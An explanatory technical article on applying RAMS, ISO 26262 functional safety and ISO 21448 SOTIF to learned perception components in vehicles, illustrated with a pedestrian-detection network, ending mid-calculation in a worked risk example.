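# Applying RAMS and SOTIF safety standards to machine-learning components in vehicles and other safety-critical systems

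## Functional safety, RAMS, SOTIF and learning-enabled components

Safety standards for vehicles, trains and industrial machinery set out how engineers should find a system's hazards and reduce the risk. Most assume that harm begins with a breakdown or a design mistake. A learning-enabled component, a part whose behaviour comes from a model trained on data, can cause harm even when everything is in working order.

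In a car with automatic emergency braking, a camera films the road, a neural network marks the pedestrians in each image, and a controller brakes if one of them is in the car's path. If the car hits someone without braking, radiation may have flipped a bit in memory while the network was computing, corrupting the output so that it omitted the pedestrian. Or the hardware and software may all have worked as intended, but the network did not recognise the pedestrian, who was carrying a sheet of plywood that hid most of her body.

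Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a flipped bit. Car makers' standard for it is ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, to road vehicles. A separate standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles* (2022), covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency can be in the specification, which might not state what the car should do when a person pushes a bicycle across a motorway, or in the performance of the components that implement it. It can lead to hazardous behaviour without any fault. The driving condition that brings this about is called a triggering condition, such as plywood that causes the car to miss a pedestrian.

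### What each vehicle standard covers

ISO 21448 applies to functions that need proper awareness of the situation and get it from complex sensors and processing algorithms, whether or not they use machine learning. It applies especially to emergency interventions and to driving automation from level 1 (assistance) to level 5 (full automation). A radar with hand-written software that mistakes a bridge for a stopped lorry is therefore in scope. The standard excludes stability control and airbags because engineers already have well-trusted ways of verifying them.

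| Event | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| A memory fault corrupts the network's computation | ISO 26262 |
| A programmer swaps two coordinates in the code that feeds images to the network | ISO 26262 |
| The network does not recognise a pedestrian behind a sheet of plywood | ISO 21448 |
| A driver stops watching the road because he overrates the braking function | ISO 21448, as reasonably foreseeable misuse |
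| A message from a back office leads the vehicle into a dangerous decision | ISO 21448 |
| An attacker tampers with the camera feed | Outside ISO 21448 (cybersecurity) |
| The beam of a lidar, a laser distance sensor, damages someone's eye | Outside ISO 21448 (hazard of the technology itself) |
| An owner deliberately uses the function in clear violation of its purpose | Outside ISO 21448 (feature abuse) |

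Functional safety and SOTIF separate hazards by cause, so the distinction can be awkward to apply after the fact. A bystander would see the car fail to brake whether the cause was the memory fault or the plywood.

### The four letters of RAMS

RAMS stands for reliability, availability, maintainability and safety, treated together over the life of a system. The term comes from the railways, where the European standard is EN 50126. IEC's *Railway applications* (2025) is the international version, derived from the 2017 European text. It is one of the railway standards based on IEC 61508, from which ISO 26262 also derives. It defines a twelve-phase process, from concept to decommissioning, and leaves numerical targets to the people who build and run the railway.

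Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, over a stated interval and under stated conditions. *Reliability*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), takes this definition from a related standard on railway quality management. The interval can be measured in time, kilometres or operating cycles. For the braking camera, a reliability requirement might be 10,000 kilometres of daytime city driving without a missed pedestrian.

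CENELEC's 2024 amendment to *Railway applications*, the current revision of EN 50126-1, defines availability as an item's ability to be in a state to perform its function at a given instant or over a given interval, provided it has the external resources it needs. Suppose the car has a runtime monitor that checks the camera images and switches off automatic braking when low sun blinds the lens. Automatic braking is then unavailable, although nothing has broken.

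Maintainability is the ability to be kept in working condition, or restored to it, under given conditions of use and maintenance. For a worn relay, this depends on access, tools and spare parts. For software, the IEC notes that corrective maintenance always involves some modification. For a trained model, that modification is usually retraining, and the retrained model may give different answers on images that the old one handled correctly.

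CENELEC uses one concept of risk for all four RAMS properties, the frequency of a loss combined with its severity. The properties differ in the kind of loss. Safety concerns harm to people, property or the environment, while the other three concern losses of operational capability, comfort or maintenance. These properties can conflict. For example, making the monitor stricter improves safety because fewer wrong outputs reach the brakes, but it reduces availability because the function is switched off for more of the time. One stated purpose of the railway standard is to manage such conflicts.

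The machine-learning literature does not always expand RAMS as the railway standards do. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) expands it as "reliability, applicability, maintenance, and safety", whereas the railway standards use availability and maintainability for the middle two terms. *Railway Applications* (SIST, 2018), the Slovenian edition of EN 50126-1, defines maintenance as a set of technical and management actions, and maintainability as a property of the item, which can be required of a design before any maintenance takes place.

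### Random failures, systematic failures and integrity levels

Engineers classify failures by mechanism because each kind needs different controls. *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* (Schäbe, 2025) quotes IEC 61508, which defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from physical degradation. A systematic failure has a definite cause that can be removed only by changing the design, process, documentation or similar factors.

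Random hardware failures have rates. If $T$ is the moment of failure, the failure rate at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t)=\lim_{\Delta t\to 0}\frac{P(t<T\le t+\Delta t \mid T>t)}{\Delta t}.$$

With a constant failure rate $\lambda$, the chance of surviving to time $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$. A chip with $\lambda = 10^{-7}$ per hour has about a 0.1% chance of failing within 10,000 hours. Schäbe points out that this formula assumes no early failures, no ageing, and conditions of use that match those in which the data were collected. Electronics without protection against the high voltage of a railway traction line may fail as soon as they are exposed to it, whatever their failure rate in the laboratory.

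Systematic failures have fixed causes, but they also occur at unpredictable times because random outside conditions trigger them. For example, a controller that cannot tolerate a low temperature within its specification fails on the first day that is cold enough. Schäbe, whose paper covers only hardware, writes that nobody has described systematic failures with probabilistic models because nobody knows how. Expert committees have instead drawn on experience to compile lists of measures, such as quality management, safety analyses, reviews and tests, which are supposed to make systematic failures negligibly rare compared with random ones.

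Integrity levels set how rigorous all this has to be. IEC 61508 and the railway standards have four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. For a function in continuous use, SIL 4 corresponds to between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-8}$ dangerous failures per hour, and each lower level allows ten times as many, up to $10^{-5}$ for SIL 1. At $10^{-5}$ or above, CENELEC uses only the term "basic integrity". These rates are only part of integrity, and the second part of IEC's railway standard treats random failures and systematic integrity in separate clauses.

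ISO 26262 defines four automotive safety integrity levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. Engineers assign a level to each hazardous event based on the severity of the possible injuries, the exposure (how often the driving situation arises) and the controllability (how well the driver or others can still avert harm). Higher levels call for more measures. Schäbe gives the example of burn-in, in which a manufacturer runs new electronics for a while before delivery so that weak specimens fail in the factory. ISO 26262 requires burn-in at ASIL C and D, IEC 61508 requires it at SIL 3 and SIL 4, and EN 50126 does not mention it. Burn-in would weed out bad processors for the braking camera but would not help with the plywood.

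### How a model comes to behave as it does

In supervised learning, the usual method for a task like pedestrian detection, developers collect examples $x_i$ (images) with correct answers $u_i$ (labels that mark the pedestrians). They choose a family of functions $h_\theta$, such as a neural network of a certain shape, whose parameters $\theta$ may number in the millions. An algorithm then searches for parameters that make the average loss on the examples small:

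$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(h_\theta(x_i),u_i\big),$$

where $L$ measures how far an answer is from the label. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from the aircraft, railway and car industries together with academic researchers, consider only learning that ends before the system enters service. They regard this restriction as a reasonable first step towards certification.

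Developers hold back some of the data from training. They use a validation set to compare versions of the model and decide when to stop training, and a test set, which should play no part in those choices, to estimate the final model's performance. (In safety standards, "validation" means showing that a finished system suits its purpose.) A test result is an average over whatever the test set contains. If 4 of the 20,000 pedestrians in a test set carry something large, missing all four instead of finding them all would raise the network's overall miss rate by only 0.02 percentage points.

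A machine-learning model can make errors even when its programmers have made no mistakes. Delseny and colleagues list three kinds of error inherent in machine learning: the chosen model family may contain no function close enough to the correct one, the training set is only a sample of the possible inputs, and training may not find the best available parameters. Bensalem and colleagues add a fourth kind, which training cannot reduce. It arises where the correct answer is uncertain, as when two people label the same image differently.

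Unusual images can occur within the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions that the designers had in mind, described by such things as road type, weather and speed. The ODD of the braking function might be city streets at up to 60 km/h, by day or under street lighting, without heavy snow. A woman carrying a sheet of plywood on a sunny afternoon is well within that ODD, and she cannot be excluded by listing road types and weather conditions.

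### Why the missed pedestrian is an awkward case

The network's mistake is clearly not a random hardware failure, because nothing has degraded. An intact copy given the same image next week will normally miss her again, and a new processor will not help. Adding a second processor that runs the same network will not help either, although duplication is a standard remedy for random failures. CENELEC warns that failures with a common cause reduce the effect of redundancy, and two identical networks share their causes of failure about as fully as two items can.

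The miss looks much more like a programming error. IADC's *Random Failure*, an entry in the drilling industry's lexicon, quotes an ISO technical report that counts software bugs as systematic failures because they exist beforehand and cause a failure when input data activate them. That description fits the plywood image reasonably well. The IEC 61508 definition also fits if retraining counts as a change to the design or the process. The wording of both definitions would therefore support classifying the miss as a systematic failure.

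She could not point to a fault in the network. With the swapped coordinates, a reviewer can show where the line of code departs from the specification. In the network, the arithmetic is correct and every parameter is the one that training produced. No specification defines which patterns of pixels are a pedestrian behind plywood, and developers trained a model because nobody could write that specification. Delseny and colleagues note that a learned component's behaviour comes from data, whereas that of classical software comes from instructions.

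In the railway vocabulary, IEC defines an error as a discrepancy between a computed value and the true or specified one, a fault as an abnormal condition that can lead to an error, and a failure as the loss of an ability to perform as required. By these definitions, the missed pedestrian is an error, but it need not involve a fault, and it is not a failure because the network never had the ability to recognise her.

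This matters because many measures against systematic failures work by comparing a design with its specification. ISO 26262 calls for specifications that are complete, unambiguous and verifiable, but "detect all pedestrians" hardly meets those criteria at the level of pixels. Bensalem and colleagues add that engineers can consider it possible that conventional safety software is perfect, but failures of learned models are too easy to find for anyone to believe the same of them.

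The sharp distinction between malfunction and insufficiency is specific to the automotive field. IEC defines functional safety for railways as the part of safety that depends on units "operating correctly in response to their inputs". Read literally, this definition covers insufficiencies as well as malfunctions. Schäbe also reports that EN 50126 lists both normal operation and fault conditions as sources of hazards. A railway engineer would therefore have grounds to examine a network's failure to detect a pedestrian without a separate SOTIF standard, but would still have no specification to check the network against.

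Bensalem and colleagues hold that a learning-enabled component must meet the same functional safety and RAMS requirements as any other part, including protection against transient and permanent faults, and that SOTIF is the crucial gap. The definitions support this view. Reliability means performing as required, whether or not anything broke, so a requirement of 10,000 kilometres without a missed pedestrian covers misses that occur without a fault as well as those caused by a flipped bit. Engineers can address hardware faults using failure rates, redundancy and half a century of practice. Misses without a fault are likely to be the larger part of the hazard, but for these engineers have a trained model, its average test result, and a standard that offers a framework for argument and guidance on measures.

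## Where ISO 26262's software rules fit a trained model and where they fail

Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, specifies how developers should work but sets no limit on how often the software may fail. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) states the underlying principle that if developers work with enough rigour, the remaining risk from software failures will be acceptable. Engineers can therefore comply without measuring an error rate, but that rate is most of what they know about a trained model.

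The rigour comes from tables of methods, which the standard grades for each ASIL as highly recommended, recommended or neither. Independent parallel redundancy, for example, can mean two different programs doing the same job side by side. The standard makes no recommendation for it at ASIL A or B, recommends it at C and highly recommends it at D.

These methods follow the V-model, in which development runs down one side of the V and testing runs up the other. Developers write the software safety requirements, design an architecture, and then design and code its smallest parts, called units. They then test the units, the integrated software and finally the complete embedded software, each against the matching development step. Salay and Czarnecki worked through the 2011 edition requirement by requirement, assuming that machine learning is used for individual components within an otherwise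 conventional design. The 2018 edition keeps the same steps, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes it as "fault-oriented".

### Requirements and traceability

The V-model depends on a complete specification. For the braking camera, a reviewer should be able to trace the hazard (the car does not brake for a pedestrian) to a safety goal, a software requirement, a unit of code and a test. This tracing fails at the requirement "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", which nobody can fully specify. Salay and Czarnecki contrast it with "detect obstacles within 10 metres", which engineers can specify precisely and program with lidar or radar. They propose a decision gate at the start of each project that bars developers from using machine learning for any safety requirement that ordinary programming can meet acceptably.

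A training set cannot replace the missing specification, because it contains a finite number of cases, while a specification covers every input, including those nobody has collected. Training is not verification either, because a model's agreement with its own training examples is not an independent check.

Developers can still write down the parts that they know. Salay and Czarnecki call this a partial specification. It might contain a sufficient condition (anything standing upright with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, is a pedestrian) and a necessary one (a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall). It might also contain invariants, which are changes to the input that should leave the answer alone. If $F$ is the classifier and $g$ shifts an image one pixel to the right, then

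$$F(g(I)) = F(I)\quad\text{for every image } I.$$

Constraints like these apply to an unlimited number of images, and a monitor can check some of the constraints while the car is driving. But they do little to ensure that the network detects the woman with the plywood. Her arms and torso are out of sight, so the sufficient condition does not apply to her. She meets the height limit, but so does a dustbin, and a network can satisfy the shift rule by missing her wherever she stands. The constraints also have what Salay and Czarnecki call a grounding problem, because "leg" and "torso" are no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian".

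Traceability has a similar problem. Developers can trace a requirement to particular functions and lines in hand-written software, but not to an identifiable group of weights in a network. They can still trace requirements for the data, such as the inclusion of partly hidden pedestrians, to the images that meet them. Salay and Czarnecki therefore rewrite the rule to require the strongest partial specification available and a specification of the data set, with riskier inputs better represented.

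### Architecture

Part 6 calls for a hierarchy of small components with distinct jobs, which assessors can understand one at a time. An end-to-end network, trained to turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, has no such hierarchy. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, add that even if an analyst found recognisable parts inside the network, retraining it on slightly different data could rearrange them arbitrarily. They recommend that the standard allow machine learning only at the component level.

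A network that only detects pedestrians, leaving tracking and braking to conventional code, fits the architectural rules much better. Of the error-detection methods in Part 6, range checks and control-flow monitoring work unchanged. Plausibility checks and external monitors need something to compare the output with, so they work only for behaviour that the partial specification covers. Diverse design can use different types of model or different training data.

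The system's architecture can also compensate for gaps the other steps leave. In a safety envelope, a programmed component meets a stricter but fully specifiable requirement, and the learned component optimises behaviour within it. For example, a programmed obstacle detector could run beside the pedestrian network. Braking for the plywood would then be justified whether or not any component recognised the person behind it, but the car would also brake for objects that a human driver would drive past.

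### Unit design

At unit level, the standard asks for such things as one entry and one exit point per function, limited use of pointers, no recursion and no hidden data flow. The code that runs a simple network can meet all of these, because there is so little of it:

```
for each layer k:
    x = max(0, W[k] * x + b[k])
```

Here `x` starts as the image, and `W[k]` and `b[k]` are tables of weights. A reviewer can read this code in a minute but can't learn from it how the model handles pedestrians, because that behaviour is in the weights. Most of the design principles don't apply to weights, and Salay and Czarnecki consider the lack of accepted equivalents for trained models a gap.

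Walk-throughs and inspections suffer most, as they require a person to follow the logic. To measure the damage, Salay and Czarnecki gave each method in the standard a weight $R(m,a)$, equal to 1 if ASIL $a$ recommends method $m$ and 2 if it highly recommends it. They set $C(m)$ to 1 if the method remains usable under a given condition and to 0 otherwise. The score for one ASIL is the usable share of the total weight,

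$$S(a)=\frac{\sum_m C(m)\,R(m,a)}{\sum_m R(m,a)},$$

and the scores below are averages over the four ASILs.

| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but an unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

The pedestrian network has neither a complete specification nor a readable implementation, and the table has no row for components that lack both. The scores still give an upper bound, because a method that works when both are missing must also work when only one is missing. At most 26% of the verification weight and 52% of the testing weight can therefore remain applicable. Partial specifications would recover some of the lost weight.

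### Unit testing and structural coverage

Unit tests have to show that a unit meets its specification, does nothing unintended and copes with abnormal input. Salay and Czarnecki conclude that at every ASIL, each failure on the test set is serious and someone must assess it. Hardware engineers may accept a very low rate of random failures because they cannot eliminate them, but programmers can fix every error they know about. The requirement is awkward for machine learning because a trained model normally still makes some known errors on the test set when development ends, and retraining to remove them may introduce others.

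The standard also requires developers to measure structural coverage, meaning how much of the implementation the tests have exercised. It lists three measures: statement coverage (the share of statements run), branch coverage (the share of branches taken), and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. These measures are useful in ordinary code because a programmer writes a separate branch for each case that needs separate treatment, so a branch that no test has entered, such as one for a blocked sensor, is an untested case.

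The two lines above contain no branch for pedestrians, darkness or plywood, so a single photograph of an empty road executes both. The only decision is the `max`, which replaces negative sums with zero, and the same photograph will almost certainly produce both positive and negative sums. MC/DC requires no further tests, because the decision has only one condition. One image without a person in it therefore achieves full statement, branch and MC/DC coverage, and would do so even if every weight were a random number.

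Researchers have proposed substitutes that measure the network's internal activity. Neuron coverage, for example, counts the neurons that at least one test input has activated. Salay and Czarnecki accept such measures as a way to meet the rule's intent, but they are weaker than the originals. A branch in code corresponds to a case the programmer had in mind, whereas a neuron need not correspond to anything, and the network's output depends on combinations of neurons. A network with 1,000 neurons that are each on or off has up to $2^{1000}$ patterns of activity, but a modest set of images may switch every neuron on at least once.

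Among the other unit tests, interface tests and tests of memory and processor use apply directly, and requirements-based tests apply to whatever the partial specification covers. Salay and Czarnecki add their own rule that developers should analyse why each test passed or failed. They count passing for the wrong reason as unintended functionality. For example, a network may detect a pedestrian only because the training images showed pedestrians next to zebra crossings.

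### Integration and the complete software

The rules fit better further up the V-model, after unit testing. Salay and Czarnecki discuss only the requirements that need special treatment for machine learning, and their detailed review ends with unit testing. This suggests that the rules for integration tests apply unchanged. Messages still have to arrive on time and in the right format, however the code that sends them was produced.

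The test environment should resemble the target environment as closely as possible, a rule that applies at unit level but matters more for the assembled system. A programmed filter usually tolerates a camera mounted a few centimetres lower than in the laboratory, but a network may not, because it may have been fitted to the view from the original position. Integration tests cannot supply the missing specification, so a team may show that every detection reaches the brakes in time without knowing which detections the network will miss.

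### What the 2017 and 2018 analyses recommended

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki counted 75 software techniques in Part 6 in 2017, of which 34 apply to units. They sorted these 34 into techniques that work on a learned component unchanged, techniques that need adapting and techniques that do not apply. Boundary-value analysis works unchanged because the tester needs no knowledge of the implementation. A walk-through needs adapting. The rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a trained model. About 40% of the unit-level techniques fell into this last group. (The 2018 report gives 83 methods. The difference matches the eight coding guidelines that it includes.)

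These figures don't measure safety. In *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2019) cite the same line of work as finding that developers can apply or adapt 70% of the highly recommended unit-level techniques, but they add that this does not show how well those techniques deal with the new kinds of failure. The 2017 paper contains a similar warning that most of the highly recommended techniques that work unchanged belong to the lower ASILs.

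Salay and colleagues made five recommendations for the standard:

- widen the definition of a hazard to include harm from the interaction of driver and vehicle without a malfunction, as when a driver becomes complacent
- require fault-detection tools suited to machine learning, for instance to find bad training data
- apply different requirements to functions that engineers can specify and functions that they cannot
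- confine machine learning to components
- state each technique by its intent, so that "no multiple use of variable names" becomes a demand for accepted ways of making an implementation clear

The 2018 report turned this programme into draft text, amending existing rules and adding twelve new ones. They cover the decision gate, data collection, choice of model, features, training and the analysis of test results. One requires developers to choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job and to justify anything less interpretable in the safety case.

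The recommendation about intent is probably the most useful of the five, and also the hardest to audit. An assessor can check a list of variable names in an afternoon, but can only offer an opinion on whether a heat map over an image makes a network "clear". Salay and Czarnecki also describe many of their requirements as the subject of active research.

### Mapping machine-learning work onto work products

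Radlak and colleagues approached the problem as consultants and engineers who had to produce the paperwork for ISO 26262. The standard defines work products, which are the documents and other results that each activity must deliver, and a project has to supply all of them or argue why it does not need one. Their 2019 mapping assigns each machine-learning activity to an existing work product, which avoids the need for a new standard.

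Radlak and colleagues map machine learning onto ISO 26262 from the concept phase (Part 3) through system and software development (Parts 4 and 6) to operation (Part 7) and supporting processes (Part 8). They say that *Automotive safety and machine learning* (Henriksson, Borg and Englund, 2018) treated the learned component as a software unit, and they object that this starts too late. If a system architect has already chosen the computer, it may lack the capacity to run the two different networks that the safety concept turns out to need.

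A hypothetical lane-keeping system for dry motorways in daylight, at up to 120 km/h, illustrates each entry. The hazard analysis identifies the risk that the model's limits cause the system to misjudge a lane, and the safety goal is to prevent lane departure. In the technical safety concept, two diverse algorithms with separate cameras vote on where the lane is. The safety analysis finds that the two networks have similar architectures and the same training data, so they are prone to the same errors, and it recommends replacing one of them.

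The data set goes through the V-model process alongside the trained model. Its requirements specify the road types and weather it must contain and how people should label it, with two independent annotators for every image and a third for a random 10%. The analysis of dependent failures reveals that someone made the second set of labels by shifting the first by a constant offset. The unit-level deliverable is a frozen model, including its weights, and any later change requires repeating the process. The final software test shows that the data set lacks winter motorways and that the runtime monitor cannot recognise winter conditions.

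Radlak and colleagues also keep back-to-back testing, which Salay and Czarnecki declared inapplicable in their 2018 report. The test compares a design model with the code generated from it. In Radlak and colleagues' mapping, it compares the network as trained with the network as installed in the car. Their reading seems better, since developers often train in one software framework and deploy in another, and the conversion can introduce errors.

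The example shows that ISO 26262's existing headings can accommodate machine-learning work. Radlak and colleagues did not build such a system, so the example does not test the process. They also leave pass and fail criteria out of scope, so a team could complete every work product and still have no agreed limit on missed lanes.

### Hardware, drivers, inference code and tools

Most of the software and electronics around a model is conventional. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes the split between ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800, the specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles that ISO published in December 2024. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the model and the AI system around it, while ISO 26262 still covers the complete vehicle function, all parts without AI, and any pre-processing or post-processing that is not itself a model.

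The camera driver and the code that resizes the image are ordinary software. The inference code, which multiplies inputs by weights, is also ordinary software. Unlike the model, it has a complete specification, because arithmetic determines the correct output for given weights and a given image. A tester can check that output to the last digit.

ISO 26262's rules on software tools are harder to apply to a trained model. Part 8 requires developers to judge whether a tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and how likely they are to notice. These judgements determine a tool confidence level from 1 to 3, and tools at levels 2 and 3 need to be qualified. Radlak and colleagues expect training frameworks to be at level 2 or 3, because the errors they introduce are hard to find by other means, and qualifying such complex tools may be difficult. Their example reaches level 1 by training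 in two frameworks with different internals and testing the results extensively. This is a fair defence against a bug in one framework, but it doesn't protect against a wrong label in training data used by both.

### A bit flip in a stored weight

ISO 26262 still covers random hardware failures, but a trained model is an unusual target for them because it typically has millions of weights in memory, and radiation or electrical disturbance can flip any bit in any of them. For example, a weight of 0.5 in the common 32-bit format has one sign bit, eight exponent bits for the scale and 23 fraction bits for the digits.

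| Bit that flips | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | about $1.7\times10^{38}$ |

Fraction bits make up 72% of the total, and a flip in one of them changes the weight by at most half its value. This often makes no difference, although it may change the result of a borderline detection. If the highest exponent bit flips and the weight's input is 0.8, the product is about $1.4\times10^{38}$, which makes every other contribution to that neuron negligible. The next layer multiplies this number by its own weights. If the route to the pedestrian score passes through a negative weight, the score falls so low that the network outputs a zero probability that a pedestrian is present. If the weight's input is 0, the product is 0 and the flip has no effect on that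 image.

A range check on the network's output will miss this fault because a probability of zero is valid, but a check on the values inside the network would catch it. The disturbance lasts only an instant, but the weight stays wrong until something rewrites it, so the network may miss pedestrians in frame after frame.

Error-correcting memory deals with most such flips. When the computer writes a 64-bit word, the memory controller typically adds eight check bits calculated from it. When the word is read, the controller recalculates the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. If a single bit has changed, the differences show which one, and the controller flips it back. If two bits in a word have changed, the controller can detect the error but not correct it. Salay and Czarnecki note that error-correcting codes, which the standard recommends at every ASIL, work equally well for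 learned components. The code no longer protects a number once it has left memory for the arithmetic unit.

Redundant execution covers that gap. The computer calculates the answer twice and compares the results, which should match exactly because the arithmetic is the same. Each run needs its own copy of the weights, because two runs that read the same corrupted weight will produce the same wrong answer. Two copies can show only that something is wrong, so the system must then fall back to a safe state or use a third copy. The same duplication was useless against the plywood, but it works here because radiation is unlikely to damage both copies in the same way.

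Engineers test such defences by inserting faults on purpose. Salay and colleagues suggest breaking links in a network or changing its weights at random. Skoglund and colleagues apply fault injection to a learned estimator of a car battery's charge, where too low an estimate could lead to overcharging and, at worst, to the battery venting gas into the cabin. A simple monitor checks voltage and temperature and can block the estimator's output. The model itself has to handle some faults that the monitor cannot catch, such as a constant offset or a value stuck within the valid range. For these, Skoglund and colleagues propose test patterns, which are inputs with a known answer and would also expose many corrupted weights. Their experiments disturb the sensor readings but leave the weights intact, so they test the model's tolerance of bad input rather than of memory faults.

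### Annex C of ISO/PAS 8800

The analyses of 2017 to 2019 were proposals from outside the standard. ISO/PAS 8800 now has an official counterpart, Annex C, titled "ISO 26262 gap analysis for ML". In the August 2024 draft, the annex contains tailoring and guidance for Part 4, on system development, and tailoring for Part 6. Tailoring means adapting or omitting an activity for a given project, with reasons. Part 4 takes up about one page of the draft and Part 6 about six, which is consistent with Salay and Czarnecki's finding that the problems are concentrated in the software rules.

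The annex is informative, so it offers guidance but imposes no requirements. A separate annex covers how to identify the software units within a system based on neural networks, which Part 6 never had to address. The main text has a separate clause on tools, which covers confidence in development frameworks. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the general direction as a shift of attention from the implementation to data and tooling.

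The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 states that applying ISO 26262 is sufficient for some AI technology. Unlike the pedestrian network, a small decision tree with readable rules and a complete specification might qualify, since developers could inspect it and measure its branch coverage much like any other code.

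## Applying the SOTIF process to a learned perception function

ISO 21448 describes an iterative process in which engineers specify a function, look for hazards and the conditions that could cause them, change the design where the risk is too high, and test until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The steps are the same for hand-written software and a neural network, but several are harder for the network because its developers cannot tell from the design which pedestrians it will miss.

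### From a triggering condition to an injury

ISO (2022) treats harm as the end of a chain of events. In the braking car, the plywood is the triggering condition, and the network's weakness at detecting mostly hidden people is the functional insufficiency. The network's output omits the woman, which ISO calls an output insufficiency because it concerns only one element of the system. The hazardous behaviour occurs at the level of the whole car, which does not brake. The car injures her only if she is in its path and neither she nor the driver reacts in time.

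Engineers can often describe a conventional sensor's insufficiencies in advance. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends. The triggering condition is a slower vehicle ahead on a bend, which the radar detects late. Engineers can use the radar's angle of view to calculate which bends are too tight, but a neural network has no data sheet that lists limits of this kind.

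*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) applies the chain to a network that misses a stop sign because of an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to fool the network. The example is borderline because the standard excludes cybersecurity threats, and a person who deliberately puts up such a patch is arguably an attacker.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen et al., 2023) points out that the standard defines triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies by their contribution to hazardous behaviour, but never defines hazardous behaviour. The paper proposes defining it as behaviour that can lead to a hazard, where a hazard is any potential source of harm. A team still has to set the boundary in physical terms, such as deciding that braking without cause is hazardous if it exceeds 3 m/s² for more than half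 a second.

### The four scenario areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| Area | Scenarios | Example for the braking camera | What shrinks the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | An adult crosses in plain view at noon | Nothing should, since the aim is to enlarge it |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | The network loses pedestrians against a low sun | Design changes |
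| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | A pedestrian carries plywood, and no developer has thought of this | Analysis, exploratory driving and observation in use |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | A man crosses in a bear costume, and the network would detect him | The same search, as a by-product |

According to *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022), identifying a hazard moves a scenario from area 3 to area 2, and mitigating it moves the scenario from area 2 to area 1. Verification then checks that the mitigation worked.

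Retraining may also make a scenario in area 1 hazardous. Until the team repeats its tests, it knows only how the old network behaved in that scenario.

These areas do not correspond directly to properties of the data. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives inputs outside the training distribution as an example of unknown unsafe situations and inputs outside the ODD as an example of known unsafe ones, but these are examples at best. The woman with the plywood is inside the ODD, the bear costume is harmless although no training image resembles it, and a network can miss a pedestrian who looks much like those it was trained on.

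### Specification and hazards

The process begins with a specification (clause 5 of the standard). For the braking function, the specification would state the speeds and conditions under which the car must brake for a pedestrian in its path, how hard it may brake, and the camera's known limitations.

Hazard identification (clause 6) then covers the vehicle's behaviour, whatever the cause. The car may fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it may brake for nothing and be hit from behind. The standard lets a team exclude a behaviour from further work only if each resulting hazard is either controllable in general or harmless, as summarised in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025). False braking passes neither test, since the driver behind cannot always stop and the collision can injure people. The analysis must also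 cover behaviour outside the ODD, such as what the function would do on a motorway.

Putze and colleagues object to this screening. ISO 26262 grades severity, exposure and controllability, whereas clause 6 of ISO 21448 omits exposure and reduces the other two to yes or no, without giving a reason. The simplification does little harm if it is only used to decide what to study further, but it leaves a team without a ranking of its hazards. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) keeps the graded scales for this step and estimates the severity of a collision from the change in speed, using crash statistics.

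The analysis covers both direct and indirect misuse. A driver who uses a motorway function in town commits direct misuse, which can be a triggering condition. A driver who stops watching the road because the car brakes by itself commits indirect misuse. That driver may not brake when the network fails to detect someone, although the inattention does not cause the network's failure.

### From accepted harm to permitted misbehaviour

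Clause 6 also requires acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. The standard lists several rationales for these criteria, such as that the function should be at least as safe as existing systems, or that it should prevent more harm than it causes.

The worked example in Annex C.2 concerns false braking. As Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct it, the function must not brake falsely more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The average distance between collisions is the distance all vehicles travel in a year divided by the number of rear-end collisions that year. A safety factor then makes the target stricter.

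This limit is cautious, because not every false braking leads to a collision, let alone an injury. The annex also shows how to derive a less strict one, by dividing the accepted rate of harm $A_H$ by three probabilities:

$$R_{HB}=\frac{A_H}{P(E\mid HB)\;P(C\mid E)\;P(S\mid C)}.$$

$R_{HB}$ is the permitted rate of the hazardous behaviour. $P(E\mid HB)$ is the probability that the behaviour occurs where it can do harm, $P(C\mid E)$ is the probability that nobody then regains control, and $P(S\mid C)$ is the probability that the result is severe.

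Suppose the accepted rate of severe injury from false braking is $10^{-8}$ per hour. Another vehicle is close behind in 5% of false brakings, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 10% of those cases, and 1% of the collisions cause severe injury. Then

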